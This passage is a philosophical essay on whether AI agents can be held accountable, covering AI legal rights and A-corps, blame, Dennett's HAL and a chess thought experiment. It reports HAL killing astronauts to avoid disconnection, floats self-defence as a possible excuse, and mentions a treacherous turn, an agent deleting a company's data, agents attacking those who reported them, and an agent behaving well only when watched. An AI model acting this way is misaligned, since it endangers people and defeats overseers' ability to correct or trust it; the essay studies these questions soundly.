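An AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to turn on people, which is called a treacherous turn. Owning property could help it gain that strength. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would keep an AI's wealth where courts could see and seize it. They add that an AI that can earn money lawfully has less to gain from rebellion, and that other A-corps would have a reason to help stop a rebel that threatened their trade.

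In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs would fight immediately if the AIs had no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the conflict. They admit that a delay could be disastrous if an AI used it to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared people. To prevent this, they suggest forbidding AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or improving themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power an offence could bring the AI, since the offence might not have harmed anyone yet.

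The case for giving AIs rights depends on whether they would be in conflict with people without those rights. If an AI would have left people alone anyway, making it rich can only add to the danger. Salib and Goldstein chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they say other games could also describe the situation. They also acknowledge that people might find it very hard to agree to take AIs' rights away once AIs were part of everyday business. Their proposed penalties would need to work before an AI became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

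A further objection is that AIs could end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues argue that this should be compared with the alternative, in which the profits of automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and people would still have the vote. But A-corps have human owners, so their profits could also go to a small number of people. Voters could tax those owners only if neither the owners nor the AIs had already used their wealth to gain too much influence over the government.

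### What the law allows

Salib and Goldstein's plan would need the largest change in the law. AI systems are now property, and anything they earn can go to their owners. Some US states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

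In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created no such status. Brensing also cites decisions in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere that refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor because only a natural person can be one. These decisions are little evidence of whether an AI system could hold a bank account, since a company can't be an inventor either but can hold an account.

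A ban on personhood for AI systems might not prevent A-corps, because the legal person would be the company, not the AIs running it. Other rules could obstruct them, such as Delaware's requirement that company directors be natural persons. Wyoming and Tennessee, however, recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software. Brensing reports that Shawn Bayern has argued that an autonomous system could in theory set up a limited liability company under existing US law, and that Lynn LoPucki wants legislators to prevent this because such companies could evade responsibility and help criminals.

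Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require A-corps for AIs that act in public, because a pedestrian can't check a self-driving car's finances before it hits her. The register they propose doesn't exist, though similar digital keys already control access to email accounts and office software. Brensing is developing a pilot with EU limited companies.

Bonds and separate funds need much less legal change. An owner can already open a $2,000 account for an AI agent to use, or give a marketplace a deposit that it may keep if the agent cheats. In both cases the money legally belongs to a person or a company, not the agent.

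## Whether predictability as a rational agent could be enough

People can influence an AI agent by giving it reasons as well as by taking money from it. Suppose an agent that schedules operations at a hospital moves a patient's surgery to 6 am, and a nurse asks why. The agent explains that the change freed an operating theatre for an emergency. She objects that the patient is 84, lives alone and can't get there at that hour. The agent admits that it should have checked, moves the operation to the afternoon, and from then on asks how patients will travel before giving them early slots. When a surgeon tells it to move his cousin up the waiting list, it refuses and explains why.

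The nurse has received an explanation, an admission, a remedy and better conduct in future. She could have predicted all of it with Dennett's intentional stance, by assuming that the agent wants patients to be treated well and believes what she tells it. The surgeon's failure to get the agent to help his cousin matters too, because an agent that did whatever the last speaker wanted would have helped. If the nurse later learned that the agent had a backup and owned nothing, she would have no reason to withdraw her complaint or to expect a worse response next time. Someone who thinks predictability is enough will ask why she would also need to know whether the agent can lose anything.

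People are in much the same position with one another. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, points out that we can't observe other people's mental states directly, so we have to judge from their behaviour whether they are open to moral demands.

### What blame can still do

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blame does for people and whether blaming an AI system can do the same. They assume only that the system has states that work like beliefs and goals, and that it can act on them. They use "blame" for anything from open anger to calmly unfriending someone.

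They give up on retribution because they don't think it is good in itself for guilty people to suffer, and they doubt that blame could harm a current AI system, which probably feels nothing and has no general desire that blame would frustrate. Blame may frustrate the desires of some systems, such as a purchasing agent whose work suffers when suppliers stop trusting it.

Blame could still change a system's behaviour, either because a human supervisor reads the complaints and reprograms it or because it learns from them directly. Altehenger and Menges think AI systems might even respond better than people, because a system that has learned from blame won't give in to temptation and a well-programmed one won't try to shift the blame. This now looks too optimistic, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's data could list the rules it had broken, and offenders in CoordX's simulated town attacked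 agents that had reported them.

Blame also starts conversations about what somebody did wrong. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the AI systems of the time could take part, because those systems couldn't explain or justify their decisions. Models now readily produce explanations, though these may not match the real causes of their decisions. But a conversation can be useful even if the wrongdoer can't join in. People still learn from discussing what American slaveholders did. Pedestrians could similarly discuss a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed ahead of other people's safety.

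People can protest against a wrongdoer who isn't paying attention, such as a dictator who will never hear of the protest. The philosophers David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas add that blame signals which norms the blamer is committed to, and that people seldom blame wrongdoers to their faces. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a diner who objected aloud would show the other customers that she was on their side, even if the robot didn't notice.

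Finally, people use blame to manage their relationships. Altehenger and Menges use the example of the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who has to draw up the staff plan. If he did it carelessly, his employer might give the job to somebody else. An employer could respond in the same way to an AI system that began to neglect the staff plan and hunt for bargains online. Regulators do something similar when they revoke a ferry company's licence after an accident.

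Protest, signalling and conversation among bystanders would work just as well if the wrongdoer were dead, so they can't establish that an AI system is accountable. They also don't require the system to be predictable as a rational agent. Residents can protest against a dangerous road junction, for example, although Altehenger and Menges might answer that a junction has no priorities to object to. Behaviour change, two-way conversation and managing a relationship better support the case for predictability, because they depend on how the agent itself responds.

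Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. For example, blaming the car could let its manufacturer off too lightly. They also argue that the apparent invulnerability of AI systems supports blaming them. Blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is normally unfair because blame hurts, but this objection mostly disappears if blame can't hurt an AI system. By Watson's standard of fairness, blaming a system with nothing to lose might be easier to justify than blaming a person. An opponent could reply that blame is only a performance if it burdens nobody.

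### The taxi that didn't stop

Altehenger and Menges leave open whether AI systems are ever blameworthy. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some are, in Watson's attributability sense, in which a system's conduct can show something bad about the system itself, which makes disapproval fitting.

Altehenger and colleagues imagine a taxi driver called Travis who cares only about profit. Driving down a narrow lane at night, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, stopping would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit. In the same situation, it makes the same calculation and runs the man over. They argue that if Travis is blameworthy because he doesn't care about the man's life, so is Tesber.

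They rely on an account by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. An agent is blameworthy for an action if the explanation for it is that the agent wanted something bad for its own sake, or didn't want something good for its own sake. Tesber must therefore be the kind of thing that can have desires. On the intentional stance this is easy, because supposing that Tesber wants profit predicts what it does. Altehenger and colleagues also consider four more demanding theories:

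- A desire is a tendency to do whatever one believes will bring something about. Tesber has such a tendency.
- A desire is a state whose function is to cause such actions. Tesber's designers or its training could have given it a state with that function.
- A desire is a matter of what a learning system treats as a reward. Tesber has one if profit reinforces its behaviour.
- A desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. Tesber may not have one, but nobody knows for certain which systems can feel.

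The missing desire must also explain the death. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, but it would be odd to say they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to everything on Earth, although that would also have saved them. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. Likewise, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and it would then have stopped. A toddler couldn't easily have acquired such a sophisticated desire, so on this account, toddlers aren't to blame for lacking it.

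This makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend partly on the state of engineering. If nobody had any idea how to build a taxi that cared about people's lives, the missing desire would explain the death no better than the missing aliens explain the crops. Tesber would then not be blameworthy, even though it ran over the same man for the same reason.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object, much as Courtenage does, that robots can't be responsible because other agents gave them their characters. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though that history might make it unfair to punish him.

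They don't claim that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. Nothing in their description suggests that Tesber could understand a complaint. The taxi company could correctly call Tesber ruthless and predict every turn it makes, but couldn't ask it to answer for the death.

### Managing an agent and reasoning with it

A two-year-old who wants a biscuit and thinks the biscuits are in the top cupboard will fetch a chair. A psychopath on parole may keep every appointment as long as missing one means prison. We can predict both from their beliefs and desires, as we can with many animals, but it is at least doubtful that we can hold either fully accountable. Altehenger and Menges accept this and use similar examples to distinguish being an agent from being blameworthy.

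*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that before language models, anything that could speak and reason could also be held accountable, so nobody had to check whether something could speak and reason without being accountable. Children are a partial exception. A four-year-old can give reasons for hitting her brother, and her parents will ask for them, but they don't hold her responsible as they would an adult.

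In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson describes two attitudes we can take to other people. When we are involved with them, we feel resentment, gratitude or forgiveness, depending on whether they show us good or ill will. When we take what he calls the objective attitude, we see them as people to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We may fight or negotiate with them, but we can't really reason with them. Strawson thinks we tend to take this attitude towards young children and people with severe mental disorders, but that we can also take it towards anyone for a while, for example to escape the strain of being involved.

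A police negotiator might predict that a gunman will calm down if she mentions his daughter. She treats him as a rational agent and chooses her words for their effect. If he complains that she is being unfair, she takes this as information about his mood and doesn't wonder whether he is right. The intentional stance helps her predict and influence him, but she isn't holding him to account.

Someone can predict how a person will respond and still hold them accountable. A woman may know exactly what her husband will say when she complains about the washing-up and still mean the complaint. Unlike the negotiator, she would have to take it back if he showed her that he had done the washing-up. The nurse could treat the scheduling agent in either way. She would merely be managing it if she said whatever was most likely to get the slot changed, but she would be reasoning with it if she was prepared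 to drop her complaint on learning that every later slot would endanger another patient.

Tamler Sommers thinks the objective attitude is less bleak than Strawson made it sound. Someone could adopt it towards everybody and still treat them as able to respond to reasons, because she would only have to stop believing that they deserve praise or blame. If he is right, the nurse could reason with the scheduling agent while doubting that it deserves either. This approach would suit AI agents well, since deserving praise or blame is the condition for accountability they are least likely to meet.

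### What Dennett asked of HAL

Dennett named the intentional stance but never thought it was enough for moral responsibility. In his essay on HAL, he points out that Deep Blue can't do anything wrong, because it plays only chess and can't even consider cheating. A human grandmaster might lose on purpose to save a life or spare a loved one humiliation, and people might blame a grandmaster who refused. Deep Blue would need to know far more about the world to face such a choice. It would also need the ability to reflect on its own thinking, which Dennett had already made a condition of responsibility in a 1976 paper on what it takes to be a person.

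He also expects a responsible agent to be open to reasons. He asks whether HAL's training for the mission could count as brainwashing, which would excuse HAL, and his test is whether new evidence and arguments can still change the agent's mind. The scheduling agent passes at least a simple version of this test, because the nurse's information changed its decision and the surgeon's request didn't.

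Reflection brings a risk of deceit. When HAL tells the astronaut that he still has "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission", he may mean it or he may be trying to save himself. Dennett thinks that an agent capable of meaning such a statement must also be capable of not meaning it. An AI agent's apology could be insincere in the same way, so the nurse should pay more attention to what the agent does with the next patient than to the apology.

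Dennett added vulnerability as a condition for accountability later, in his 2019 argument about robots that make promises. In the HAL essay, vulnerability mainly helps to excuse HAL. HAL kills because the astronauts plan to disconnect him, and Dennett suggests that self-defence might excuse this, especially if nobody had told HAL that disconnection was reversible. An agent that knew it had a safe backup couldn't use this excuse. It would have less to lose than HAL and would be more to blame for the same killings.

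### People nobody can punish

If accountability required the possibility of a penalty, people would stop being accountable once they could no longer be penalized. Suppose a man with two days to live tells his niece that in 1998 he hit and killed a cyclist with his car and drove away. He has no money, and no court could try him in time. He would still owe the cyclist's family an answer if they asked why he hadn't stopped, and he couldn't refuse on the grounds that it was too late to penalize him.

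He may still have something to lose, such as his niece's good opinion. But even if he didn't care what she or anyone else thought of him, he would still owe the family an answer, and his indifference would probably make them angrier.

Suppose a king whom no court may try orders his soldiers to burn a village that hasn't paid its taxes. The survivors may call him unaccountable, meaning that nobody can make him answer for the burning. This is a complaint because they think he ought to answer for it, which nobody would think of a flood.

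A person can keep a promise without fearing a penalty. Suppose a woman borrows $3,000 from a neighbour with no paperwork. The neighbour develops dementia and forgets the loan, which nobody else knows about, but the woman still repays it on the day she promised. She was answerable for the debt all along, although nobody could have enforced it.

An agent can therefore owe others an answer even if nobody can force it to give one or punish it. Bovens would say that the king isn't accountable, because no forum could impose consequences on him. That accurately describes a flaw in the king's constitution and is a good reason to change it, but it doesn't release him from what he owes the villagers. Legal liability depends much more on enforcement than moral accountability does.

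These examples are all of people, though, and people grow up vulnerable. Their parents scold them, and they learn how it feels to lose a friend's trust. Someone who thinks accountability requires vulnerability could say that an agent must have been exposed to such losses at some time, even if nothing can harm it now. The human examples can't rule that out. But backups matter little to this version of the objection, because a restored agent keeps whatever it had learned when the backup was made. Developers also correct AI models many times during training. Whether this correction is enough like a childhood doesn't depend on whether anyone can punish the model today.

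### Being open to blame

Strawson thought we could learn what responsible agents are by looking at how people hold one another responsible. *Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer, 2018) compares two ways of understanding this idea, using fashion and color. Clothes are fashionable because the people who set fashions treat them as fashionable, so those people can't all be wrong. If responsibility were like this, people could make AI agents responsible just by treating them that way. We also identify red things by how they look to us, but the property that makes them look red is there whether or not anyone sees it. Everyone could be wrong about the color of an object in strange light, and if responsibility is like redness, everyone could be wrong to blame AI agents.

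McGeer thinks responsibility depends on a real ability to recognise and respond to moral reasons, which other people help to build. She compares this ability to speaking a language, a skill that people gradually lose without practice, unlike the fragility of a glass, which lasts even if the glass is left alone. Being blamed is part of how people practise the moral skill. Someone who resents a wrongdoer asks her to explain herself or to admit the fault and do better, and her remorse invites forgiveness. If she argues that the complaint is wrong, the two of them have to work out who should change. For McGeer, a responsible agent needs only to be susceptible to this influence, "experienced as a form of moral address". Altehenger and Menges cite both Vargas and McGeer for the idea that blame can help people become better at responding to reasons.

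One middle position between requiring a stake and requiring only predictability is that the right kind of predictability includes a stake. An agent that is open to blame behaves in a recognisable way, so we can detect it by taking the intentional stance. But we can predict its behaviour only by supposing that it cares about something the blame concerns, such as treating patients well. Such an agent has a functional stake, because harming a patient sets back one of its goals.

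Backups don't remove a stake of this kind. If the scheduling agent's mistake blinds a patient, restoring yesterday's version of the agent won't bring back her sight. An agent whose goal was to protect her can't undo that failure. Copying protects an agent only from losses to itself, so anyone who concludes that a copied agent has nothing at stake is assuming that it cares only about itself. However, the patient's blindness isn't a sanction, because nobody imposed it on the agent for what it did. An agent could therefore have a stake in its conduct even if nobody could penalise it.

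Being open to blame requires more than giving in to it. Suppose the hospital staff complain to the agent about 100 mistakes that it made and 100 that it didn't. If it apologises for 95 of the real mistakes and 90 of the imaginary ones, it is responding mostly to the fact that someone is unhappy. If it instead admitted 95 of the real mistakes, disputed 90 of the imaginary ones, and then made fewer mistakes of the kind it had admitted, even with patients nobody had complained about, the staff would have good evidence that it treats blame as a claim about its conduct that may be true or false.

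Many current AI agents would struggle to keep improving. McGeer borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle the idea that each performance of a skill changes later ones, because "the agent is still learning". But a language model's apology in one session makes no difference to the next unless the software saves a note or the developer retrains the model. An agent with lasting notes could develop something like McGeer's skill, but one that started afresh each session could be polite without learning from what it had done before.

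McGeer's word "experienced" may also require more than behaviour can reveal. She suspects that human emotions do a lot to make people responsive to blame, but leaves the details for later work. If an agent has to feel something when people blame it, we can't use the intentional stance to determine whether it qualifies.

Gogoshin thinks views like McGeer's expect too much of blame. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. He already knows he should keep his promise. His friend's resentment gives him something unpleasant to avoid next time, which is a different reason from the one he ignored. In Gogoshin's view, blame works directly only on behaviour, and holding people responsible requires only that they can reliably follow moral rules, so a robot that could do this would be responsible too. Acting for the right reasons is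 a higher standard, and Gogoshin doubts that our practices of praise and blame either test for it or produce it.

This account fits the fact that the nurse can see little of the agent's reasons. But if good behaviour is enough, it becomes harder to say what an agent lacks when it behaves well only to avoid a penalty.

### Three chess players

Dennett's example of a grandmaster who loses on purpose suggests a way to compare agents. Suppose a nine-year-old girl in hospital is close to tears after losing nine games of chess in a row to the software on her tablet. A nurse asks the software to go easier on her.

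An ordinary chess program can't take the request into account and wins again. A conscientious agent has several backups, owns nothing and doesn't mind being switched off. It admits that it should have noticed and starts making a few believable mistakes, and the following week it does the same for another child without anyone asking. An agent that obeys only under threat wants to win and to stay switched on. It ignores the nurse until she threatens to switch it off, plays gently while she watches, and goes back to beating the girl soundly as soon as she leaves.

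| | Chess program | Conscientious agent | Agent that obeys only under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants | To win | The child to enjoy the game | To win and to stay switched on |
| Does the nurse's reason change how it plays? | No | Yes | No |
| Does a threat to switch it off change how it plays? | No | No, and none is needed | Yes |
| Does it play gently when she has gone? | No | Yes | No |
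| Can it answer for how it played? | No | Yes | Yes, but it will say whatever keeps it running |

Each of these agents is easy to predict as a rational agent, so predictability alone doesn't make an agent accountable. Having something to lose doesn't seem to matter most either. The nurse could take the most from the agent that obeys only under threat, but she can only manage it, as the negotiator managed the gunman. The conscientious agent has nothing she could take away, but it listens to her complaint, answers it and changes.

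Someone who thinks stakes are essential could object that this confuses being accountable with being good. We hold crooks to account, and an honest person isn't more accountable than a crook. That's true, and one part of accountability does apply to the agent that obeys only under threat, because sanctions work on it. A court could deter a similar agent that had money. But we usually think a crook is accountable because he understood what he was doing and can answer for it, not because he has a house to lose. He would still be just as answerable if he gave the house away, though he would be harder to fine.

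The conscientious agent is harder to deal with if it stops being conscientious. Suppose an update changes its goals and it starts mocking children who lose. If it is still open to criticism, the nurse can tell it to stop and explain why. Otherwise, threatening it won't work, and someone will have to switch it off or repair it. Parents who want it to suffer for what it did won't get that, and any compensation will have to come from the hospital or the company that supplied the software.

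This is a good reason to want AI agents, or at least their operators, to have something to lose. A bank asks even an honest customer for collateral because it may be wrong about her or she may change, though she would owe the money even without collateral.
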